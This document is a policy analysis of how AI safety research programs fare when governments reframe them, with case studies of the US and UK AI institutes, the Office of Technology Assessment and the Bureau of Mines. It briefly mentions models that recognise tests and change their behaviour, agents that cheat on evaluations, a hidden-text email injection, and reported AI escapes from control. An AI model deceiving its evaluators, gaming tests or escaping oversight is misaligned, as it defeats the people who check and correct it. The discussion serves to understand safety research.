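# Designing technical AI safety research programs that survive shifts in political framing

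## What it means for a safety research program to survive

Technical AI safety research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, how to detect when they do not, and how to limit the damage. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for it, but they do not all give the same reason. A program's frame is the purpose its funders give to justify paying for it. In 2023, Western governments usually framed this research as safety. Officials have since framed it as national security, competition with China or consumer protection. A team hired by one government under one frame may have to ask the next government for money under another.

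### The research itself

One example can illustrate the five fields that matter most here. A dental practice lets an AI assistant read its patients' emails, book their appointments and order supplies.

Alignment research tries to make a system use its abilities in line with human intentions, a definition close to the one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An assistant that books a dentist's appointments is misaligned if it has learned to keep the calendar full when the dentist wanted the most urgent patients seen first, however efficiently it books. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before putting the assistant into use, the dental practice might send it 500 invented emails, some from strangers asking for a patient's records, and count its mistakes. Interpretability research explains a model's behavior, often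 from its internal workings, such as why the assistant keeps moving older patients to the late afternoon.

Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within set limits even if its aims differ from its operators'. Engineers also use "control" more loosely, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention in it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the narrower sense when it describes safeguards that work even while the AI tries to subvert them. At the dental practice, such safeguards could be a spending limit the assistant cannot alter and a second, simpler program that checks every order. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack, such as an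 email with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the patient list.

These fields depend on one another. Some leading models can now recognize a test and behave differently because of it, which makes evaluation results harder to trust. Casper and colleagues list closer monitoring during the test as a possible remedy, and monitoring is a control problem. A program that drops its control researchers may therefore weaken its evaluations even if the evaluation budget stays the same.

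Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers. It compared safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. About 83% of collaborations were within one group, and the two groups meant different things by "alignment". A funder who changes the official terms is therefore entering an existing disagreement among researchers.

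### What a frame does

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account in political communication. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that favors a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgment or remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

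The same scheme fits a single AI experiment. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can help a beginner break into a power company's network. Under a safety frame, the problem is a dangerous product, the cause is a developer who released it too early, and the remedy is better safeguards. Under a national security frame, the cause is hostile states and criminals, and the remedy may be a classified briefing. Under a competition frame, the problem is that buyers distrust domestic models, and the remedy is a standard that reassures them. The laboratory's first month of work could be identical in all three cases, but the frame would probably affect who sees the result and which experiment comes next.

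Frames also work by omission. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

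Program managers may not be able to win funding by finding the right phrase, though that experiment can tempt them to try. Entman warns that a frame in a text need not influence its readers, because they bring frames of their own. There is also direct evidence against assuming that war language sells science. *War in the Abstract* (Mohapatra, Lydon-Staley and Bassett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 people rated research descriptions with and without war language. The war language lowered credibility by about 0.18 of a point on the rating scale and slightly lowered willingness to fund the work. At most, it made the work seem a little more urgent. These were lay readers, and a metaphor is different from a real military use, so the result is weak evidence of how a defense official would react.

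### Changed words and changed funding

A new political frame can change what a program calls its work, what it funds, or both. Sometimes only the name changes. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported that President Trump ordered US agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that some agencies were still using the old term in December. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing center, has had a web page on the subject since 2017. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, none of which depend on the new name.

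The best evidence that research can keep its funding but drop out of official statistics when its description changes comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, uses software to sort its awards by their titles and summaries, then reports to Congress how much it spent in each of more than 300 categories. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from awards that did not support DEI activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed 37,790 continuing awards through that year. Among projects in the category for minority health research, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects that dropped out of the category kept their money.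 Reviewers who did not know how the software had classified the projects examined 50 of these, chosen at random, and judged that 42 had met the category's definition the year before.

More than the wording may have changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 such projects and found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the population, though Xie and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from the edited record whether the research changed too. Rewording also did not protect everyone. After statistical adjustment, awards that named sexual and gender minorities were 37.8 percentage points more likely to end early than others. The objection there seems to have been to the subject itself, in which case rewording would not have helped. The first thing for a safety program facing a new government to find out is whether officials object to its wording or to its research question.

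Word counts are poor evidence for the same reason. The news outlet Grist found that National Science Foundation (NSF) grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. Part of the fall came from fewer approvals, and part apparently came from applicants avoiding the phrase, since "extreme weather" became more common. The count alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Mentions in NSF grant summaries also fell by 40% in 2017, according to WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts*, though it was unclear at the time whether the research faced any real threat.

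Budget totals can mislead in the other direction. Eos reported that NSF still provided more than $8 billion in fiscal year 2025 but made 20% fewer new grants and ended thousands of existing ones. Xie and colleagues learned more by checking summaries against records that the 2025 review did not control, such as whom a clinical trial had enrolled. For an AI program, the equivalent records would be its test logs and the list of models it has examined.

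### Who pays, and whom they answer to

A frame lasts only as long as funders can defend it to the people they answer to. A science agency answers to a legislature and, less formally, to the scientists who review its grants. It must be able to say the work is sound and falls under a heading the legislature wants to support. NIH's 300 categories exist partly for that purpose. A defense agency has to connect the work to a military need or a threat, and it may have to show that publishing the results would not help an opponent. Researchers often approach such agencies with dual-use framing, which presents the same research as serving both safety and another purpose.

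AI companies answer to investors, customers and regulators. Casper and colleagues point out that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are a leading obstacle to selling them, so companies can defend safety research as product work. But companies also change their language. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that the word "safety" was rare in OpenAI's public writing from 2016 to 2018 and rose five-fold in 2023–2024. When the US government later asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote about national security or global competition, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A program that turns to companies to avoid a government's language may find them using the same language.

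Philanthropies answer to a founder or a board, not to voters. They usually need to say that their money paid for something nobody else would have funded, which makes them more willing to support an unfashionable frame. However, a program can end if one donor changes their mind.

### Six things a program can lose

A safety research program survives if its research functions continue, whatever happens to its name or office. Survival has at least six parts, and a program can lose any one of them while keeping the others.

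| What a program can lose | What to ask | A loss that outsiders may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Is there enough, for long enough, to finish the research? | The total holds, but new projects stop |
| Staff | Do the people who know how to do the work remain? | Managers fill the posts that researchers left |
| Mandate | May the program still study its original questions? | The legal text stays the same while the yearly priorities change |
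| Access to models | Can researchers examine the systems that matter, before release where necessary? | Companies offer only what any customer can buy |
| Freedom to publish | Can outsiders read the methods and results? | Reports appear late, or only as summaries |
| Independence of findings | Can the program reach a conclusion that its funder or a company dislikes? | Researchers stop running tests that might embarrass someone |

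The last two are easy to confuse. A laboratory with classified results may report honestly to its minister but publish nothing, while another may publish all its results on questions chosen by a sponsor.

A program can keep its name and funding but lose its ability to do safety research, as an invented case shows. The Office of Model Testing has 40 researchers, a budget of $20 million a year and agreements to test three companies' models before release. Its researchers mainly study whether models behave differently when they have reason to think nobody is watching. A new government keeps the name, raises the budget to $25 million and asks the office to rank domestic models against foreign ones. Two of the companies let their agreements lapse because a ranking gives them no information they need before a release. Within 18 months, 15 researchers leave, including everyone who could design tests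 that models do not recognize as tests. The minister's press staff begin to approve each report. The office has a larger budget than before, but it has lost its original research question, most of its access to unreleased models, its key staff and its freedom to publish.

Suppose instead that the new government abolishes the office. A university hires 12 of the researchers and takes over the testing software. A trade ministry and a foundation together provide $9 million a year for work on "product reliability", and all three companies sign new agreements. Two years later the group publishes its study of unwatched models, including a result that one of the companies would have preferred to keep private. The program has lost its name and more than half of its money and staff, but its research function has survived.

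No formula combines the six measures, and some losses are easier to repair than others. A legislature can restore a budget in a year, but a team that needed five years to learn its craft may never reassemble. The slowest loss is probably mission drift, in which a program gradually changes the questions it studies to keep its funding, so there is no specific date on which anyone could object.

### The designer's problem

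Safety research takes years because a program has to recruit people, negotiate access to models, build tests and find out which tests work. Official vocabulary has recently changed faster than that. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that focused on AI safety, days before Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. At the Paris summit in early 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety, as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts. The summits' themes went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" between 2023 and 2026, and the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. *Position* (2026) compares these changes and attributes each to a separate cause. If that is right, watching one party or one capital will not be enough to predict the next frame. A doctoral student who began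 in autumn 2023 could have worked under all of these vocabularies, and under the superintelligence order, before finishing a thesis.

The wording of grants may change even before the government does. In a study of 17,701 new NIH grants, diversity-related wording fell by 51% between October and November 2024, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. The new administration did not take office until January, so its orders cannot explain that drop. Anticipation of the new administration might explain it, as might a change in the mix of grants.

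Long awards help less than they seem to if the funder releases the money one year at a time, because the funder can then impose a new frame every year. In 2025, NIH reviewed projects already under way as each came due for its next year of money. Xie and colleagues looked at continuing awards whose summaries contained at least one of 235 terms that NIH later used to screen applications. That year, 39.7% of the summaries lost every such term, compared with 0.08% the year before.

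## What happened to the American and British testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

The United States and Britain each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both still exist under other names. The American institute (the "US center") became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in fall 2026. The British institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both governments also published descriptions of the work under the new names, so readers can track what the institutes do as well as what they are called.

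### The US center under three names

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 provided the first framing, which was broad. In the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The order's first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which requires standardized evaluations (GovInfo). Its definition of the most powerful models also mentions systems that could evade human control through deception. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST in November. On November 2 NIST announced an accompanying consortium, which brought together more than 280 outside organizations to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI (NIST, 2026).

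Biden's list of harms was meant for the whole government, and the institute's own early work was narrower. By September 2024 the institute had drafted guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) is a reply to that draft from a trade association with nearly 400 members. So the institute was already working on misuse, which fits a security frame well, before the government changed.

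President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office. In January 2025 he told three of his advisers to review every policy and action that agencies had taken under it, according to the text in the Federal Register (2025). The institute's future was in doubt, since the Commerce Department had created it at Biden's direction. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced his decision on June 3, he kept the institute and gave it a new name and a new account of its purpose. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The statement made the center industry's main contact in the government for AI testing, and it set six tasks:

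1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
3. Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
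4. Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave).
5. Work with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

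The institute of 2024 could have done most of the work on guidelines, voluntary agreements and weapons tests without changing course. The comparisons with foreign systems were new. The word "demonstrable" may matter as much as any item on the list, because it favors dangers that tests can show today. Researchers would find it harder to justify preparing for an ability that no model had yet displayed.

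The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include AI adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment. Most of the six new task groups deal with measurement, documentation and draft standards, but two make it harder to generalize about what the new political framing allowed. NIST said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, which means the group had stopped even though Lutnick had listed those risks as a priority. NIST also announced a group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", which it will run with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. This group will probably focus on bias that misleads analysts,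 which may differ from bias that affects hiring or lending.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

Executive Order 14434, in which Trump told agencies on September 29, 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), has little legal effect. The order applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It defines SI using the definition of AI already in US law. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Agencies had no deadline for changing their pages, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

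The reasons for the order had little to do with testing. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) connected it to a fear in Washington and Silicon Valley that public hostility to AI and data centers would slow the technology down. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of Americans thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, and 9% preferred the new one, "super intelligence". NSF now applies the new term to its past work too, saying it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s".

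By early November the US center had its third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's June 2025 list of tasks, with "AI" changed to "SI". The only other substantive change is that "NIST staff" replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The page still uses the name "Department of Defense", although the administration has renamed it the Department of War.

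A new word can still cause practical trouble. Wiley's lawyers point out that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs, which would be awkward for a center whose tasks include leading on international standards. Not everyone in American government will adopt the term, either. Giella reported that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, expected Congress to do the same. The US center may therefore have to explain its work to Congress, which funds it, in terms Congress does not use.

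### The British renaming

In the British institute's founding paper of November 2023, the government set out four areas for testing: abilities that could help attackers, effects on society (including biased outputs and discrimination), the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In a UK government press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the release also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of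 speech.

Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (checking that organizations adopt AI responsibly). He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In a ministerial statement of the same date, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to accept for bias, which was part of the plan in the institute's founding paper. But it may fairly describe what the researchers had actually worked on, since planned work isn't always carried out.

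The letter did discuss loss of control, near the end, after the passages on weapons and crime. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come from malicious people but also "from the models themselves", and that the government could not ignore them. The ministerial statement contains almost the same passage and adds that the institute would be critical to this work. The press release did not mention loss of control, so anyone who read only that could reasonably have concluded that Britain had abandoned the subject.

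In November 2026 the British emphasis changed again, though the institute kept its name. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published on November 30. His appeal was to other countries, not an instruction to the institute, and it is too recent to have changed much. But the prime minister was now talking about loss of control, a subject that researchers had kept working on through 21 months under a security label.

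### Which functions lasted

The table below compares what each government wrote before and after each renaming. "Dropped" means a function disappeared from the official description. Researchers may have continued the work, and the chemical and biological group shows that the opposite can also happen. The starting point for the US center comes partly from Biden's order, which covered more than the institute, so the table may overstate what the center lost in June 2025.

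| Function | UK AISI, February 2025 | US center, June 2025 | US consortium, May 2026 | US center, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological weapons tests | Kept | Kept | Biological work restarted | Kept |
| Tests of foreign models | Added | Added | Not mentioned | Kept |
| Standards | Not mentioned | Kept, as voluntary standards | Kept | Kept |
| Bias | Dropped; other teams in the ministry cover it | Dropped | Included, for intelligence analysis | Still absent |
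| Societal harms | Narrowed; work on crime added | Dropped | Included, as "risks and impacts" | Still absent |
| Loss of control | Kept | Dropped | Not mentioned | Still absent |
| International work | Kept, with allies | Kept, with a new aim | Not mentioned | Kept |

Weapons tests have survived most consistently. Officials in both countries kept them each time they renamed an institute, and NIST revived the consortium's biological work after it had lapsed. The two countries added tests of foreign models within four months of each other. This has since led to visible work in the United States, where the center assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download.

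Work on bias and broader societal harms fared worst, though it survived elsewhere in government. In Britain it moved to other teams in the same ministry. In the United States some of it stayed at NIST, outside the center, where one consortium group is building tools to assess the "risks and impacts" of AI for an existing NIST program. Research can evidently continue after leaving an institute. For the researchers involved, much depends on whether they and their access to models move with it, which the official documents don't cover.

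Loss of control is the hardest row to judge. None of the US center's six tasks mentions it, and the closest, the search for "covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' systems. But the center's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST has listed new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. Both pieces of work would interest people worried about loss of control as well as people who only want reliable tests. The center seems to have kept working on part of the subject by treating it as a measurement problem.

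International work shows a similar gap between the mandate and the daily activity. Lutnick's wording was about resisting foreign regulation and dominating standards, but NIST lists joint work between the US center and UK AISI, and a set of shared testing practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network's name does not include the word "safety", so it would be acceptable to a ministry that disliked the term.

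In March 2026, with Lutnick's six tasks still in force, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment to favor American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests of whether models help people build biological weapons could fit under the last two, but the list does not mention them. Judging by the list alone, a manager at the center would have found it easier that spring to argue for studying Chinese models than for studying how American models behave when their inputs suggest nobody is monitoring them.

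### Two directors in four months

The US center lost two directors in 2026 while its written tasks stayed the same. The first was Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and news outlets published two accounts of his removal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on April 23 that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and then, while he was still onboarding, picked Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

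In The Washington Post's harsher account, as relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security".

Accounts differ over whether Burns ever really held the job and why he lost it. The first difference may be mostly a matter of wording. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* put his time in office at four days, and someone four days into a government job could well be "onboarding". Mitchell's article also carries a note that an earlier version had described Burns as leaving the center, which suggests he had already started there. The Post's explanation for why he lost the job is the more convincing one, because the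 timing fits and the department offered no other. The later reports may repeat the Post, though, so their agreement adds less support than it appears to.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned as the center's director after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, but Commerce's April statement had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

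It had not done so by November 8, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. The six tasks did not change, so an outsider who checked only the mandate would have missed most of what happened to the center that year.

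Burns's case shows a risk in recruiting people who have worked at a leading AI company. They know how its models are built and tested, which is a good reason to hire them. But they can lose the job because of that same experience when the government quarrels with the company, and a program cannot predict which company will be out of favor next.

### The two budgets

The Associated Press put the US center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. IFP, an American think tank, put the US center's operating budget at $15 million, which would make the British budget between five and six times as large. The two US figures may cover different things, but on either one Britain spends several times as much on its institute, even though the leading American developers are far larger than any British one.

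IFP also estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it in preparing the country for advanced AI. IFP was arguing for more funding, so its estimate is not neutral, but it is close to what Britain already spends. Lutnick's statement had added the assessment of foreign systems to the center's work without mentioning money. A small team that receives new duties without new staff has to neglect some of its old ones, even if no official orders a cut. That could be how a function such as the biological security group lapses while remaining a stated priority, though NIST has not given that explanation.

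### Frame, institution or events

The new frames explain part of this record, since both governments moved toward security and then, as one would expect, dropped work on bias and kept weapons tests. Party politics explains less. The United States renamed its institute after a change of party, but in Britain a Labour government inherited the institute from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept its name for seven months before changing it. Kyle may have been thinking partly of Washington, since he acted three weeks after Trump ordered the review and only days after Vice President Vance spoke at the Paris summit. But the reasons he gave were the public's expectations of such an institute and 18 months of rising AI abilities in areas that matter to national security.

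A security frame could include or exclude research on loss of control. Kyle treated a model that escapes human direction as a security risk, while Lutnick's list, which also emphasized national security, left it out. Somebody therefore had to argue for including the subject, and in Britain the minister could cite an argument from an international scientific report.

The host institutions probably mattered too. NIST had worked on voluntary standards and measurement long before AI became a concern, and those parts of the center's work changed least. In both countries, unwanted functions could also move elsewhere within a large host. Having a large host protected the people in charge much less than it protected the work, as Burns found.

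Outside events best explain why the institutes tested foreign models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download, and within five months ministers in London and Washington had asked their institutes to examine models from abroad. Events may also explain why loss of control returned to the political agenda. By September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump was asking companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and Burnham's appeal followed two months later.

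Comparing two countries cannot establish which of these causes matters most, especially when the two share intelligence, test many of the same companies' models and react to the same news. Singapore, Japan and several other countries have similar institutes, and comparing their mandates would be a better test. Records of which evaluations each institute ran each month would also be a better test, since the mandates did not reliably reflect the work.

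When the American institute was renamed in June 2025, under a new government, its tasks also changed. The same government renamed it again in fall 2026 but kept its tasks almost word for word, even though the second name was stranger. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that new officials with new aims are a greater risk to a program than a new name.

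## Science agencies that were closed or broken up

Three cases from older American agencies can show what happens to research when a government abolishes the office that does it. The AI testing institutes can't show this because neither has closed. Congress stopped funding its own advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1995, and voted the same year to close the Bureau of Mines. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the end of its Office of Research and Development.

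### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 because it wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces that wish to the early 1960s, when one senator complained that committees were relying on testimony from the same scientists who would spend the money. OTA mainly produced long studies of subjects such as acid rain or nuclear waste, and each usually took one to two years. The studies set out several policies and their likely consequences, but OTA could not recommend a policy.

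The agency produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its annual funding rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. About 200 people worked there at the end, and 58% of the research staff had doctorates, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*. Congress capped the agency's own employees at 143, so the figure of 200 probably includes contractors.

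OTA's founders tried to protect it from party politics. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Only the board, the director or a committee chair could request a study, and committee chairs often did so together with their committee's senior minority member.

The oldest complaint against OTA was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Kunkle found that members of Congress raised this concern before OTA existed. In 1995 Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, argued that the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. He called OTA's service "invaluable", so he was not objecting to its quality. Others objected to its speed. Representative Robert Walker, who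 chaired the House Science Committee, said studies had arrived after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, agreed that this sometimes happened but said researchers gave interim reports and testimony when asked.

The charge of bias centered on missile defense. In the 1980s an OTA study cast doubt on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused at least one of its divisions of putting discrediting the plan ahead of balance. Experts from the missile defense office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it. Rush Holt, who served in the House after OTA closed, said in 2016 that the technology plainly would not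 work as its supporters claimed and that OTA had said so. Approval by a board with equal numbers from each party could not stop the losing side from calling a study's result political.

OTA's defenders responded most directly to the charge that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican who would have chaired OTA's board had it survived, argued that members of Congress were getting too much advice from people with an agenda and needed an "honest broker".

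The votes on whether to keep OTA were close. In June 1995 Houghton proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House preferred his version to a rival one by 228 to 201 but then voted against the agency, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported. After Democrats nearly revolted over how the House had handled the votes, it adopted a transfer by 220 to 204. On July 20 the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45, a result that five senators could have reversed by changing sides, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers ended OTA's funding, agreeing with Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, that it was "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The Senate's bill cut Congress's own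 budget by $200 million, about a tenth of which came from closing OTA.

Most of the staff stayed to finish their studies. Herdman expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with the usual 50 or so (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). Staff photocopied some reports because there was no time to print them, and abandoned others, including one on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. OTA closed on September 29, 1995. Its last project was a set of CD-ROMs with more than 100,000 pages of its work, excluding testimony and informal memos. Nearly everything OTA had published remained available, but Congress no longer had a team to answer new questions.

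US law made OTA easy to close because it separates a program's authorization, the law that permits it to exist and be funded, from its appropriation, the yearly law that provides the money. Congress withheld OTA's appropriation and left its authorization in place. The law that created OTA was still in force in 2020, including the rules for appointing its board, which no longer met. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the agency, but the final spending law did not include the money.

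GAO eventually took over the work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and in November 2002 GAO published a study of biometric technology for border security. By then Congress had gone seven years without a technology assessment office of its own. The replacement was small at first, and GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. It formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, which grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). OTA was about that size when it closed, though the GAO team also audits federal science programs.

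The revived function also has budget problems. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an advocacy page, warned that proposed cuts could eliminate GAO's technology assessments. That had not happened by April 2026, when GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) listed 44 assessments finished or under way since 2019, including three on generative AI. But GAO's budget had been flat since fiscal year 2024, and even with the requested increase, its workforce would be 10.2% smaller than at the end of that year. As of 2020, Congress had never passed a law specifically authorizing GAO to assess technology. For two decades, GAO did this work under instructions in committee reports, while OTA remained authorized by law but had no funding.

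OTA's narrow list of clients was probably the design choice that hurt it most. Its supporters told Leary that the rules keeping it neutral also kept it away from most members, so the Republicans who took over committees in 1995 knew little about it. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues instead that OTA had established its neutrality by the end of the 1980s but failed to distinguish itself from competing agencies. The two accounts are compatible, since a member who had never used an OTA study had no way to tell it from a GAO report. GAO seems to have learned from this. Its senior officials now act as "ambassadors" to members without committee leadership posts, and its science team publishes two-page explainers as well as long studies.

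### The Bureau of Mines and NIOSH

The Bureau of Mines was established in 1910. It first concentrated on explosives and mine disasters, and a 1969 law extended its work to other dangers in mining, according to NIOSH's *History of the Mining Program*. The bureau also researched pollution and materials, and collected information on about 100 minerals.

Unlike OTA, the U.S. Bureau of Mines had the support of an industry. The Northern Miner's *U.S. Bureau of Mines axed* reported that mining companies campaigned unsuccessfully to save it. In September 1995 the same Congress that was closing OTA to save money voted to close the bureau too. The U.S. Department of the Interior, which ran the bureau, reported that almost $100 million, or 66%, of the bureau's 1995 programs ended and about 1,000 employees lost their jobs. The Northern Miner had expected about 1,200 job losses. The US Geological Survey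 took over minerals information, and the Department of Energy took over certain health, safety and materials programs.

The Department of Energy ran the mine safety research only temporarily. Congress wanted it to move to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that studies workplace hazards. Congress told both agencies to consider the concerns of industry and labor, and to keep some of the research in the West. CDC's *Transfer of Bureau of Mines Health and Safety Research Programs* describes the transfer. NIOSH took over daily management in June 1996 under an agreement with the Energy Department. In October, 413 full-time posts moved to NIOSH, 336 in Pittsburgh and 77 in Spokane, Washington. The agencies waited until December to make the transfer permanent, partly to simplify employees' tax and benefit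 records. Everyone in the mine health and safety program kept a job in one of the new divisions.

The research changed gradually after the move. NIOSH, a health institute, slightly increased work on dust and noise, tripled its effort on tracking injuries and disease, and reduced research on fires, explosives and roof collapse. It also began moving resources from underground coal mines to surface mines and other minerals. CDC justified these changes by noting that about 10% of underground coal miners were still breathing more dust than the standard allowed, while deaths from fires and explosions had fallen sharply. The changes could be mission drift or a new manager's sensible response to the data. Disaster prevention still received 49% of the program's resources in fiscal year 1997, which favors the second explanation.

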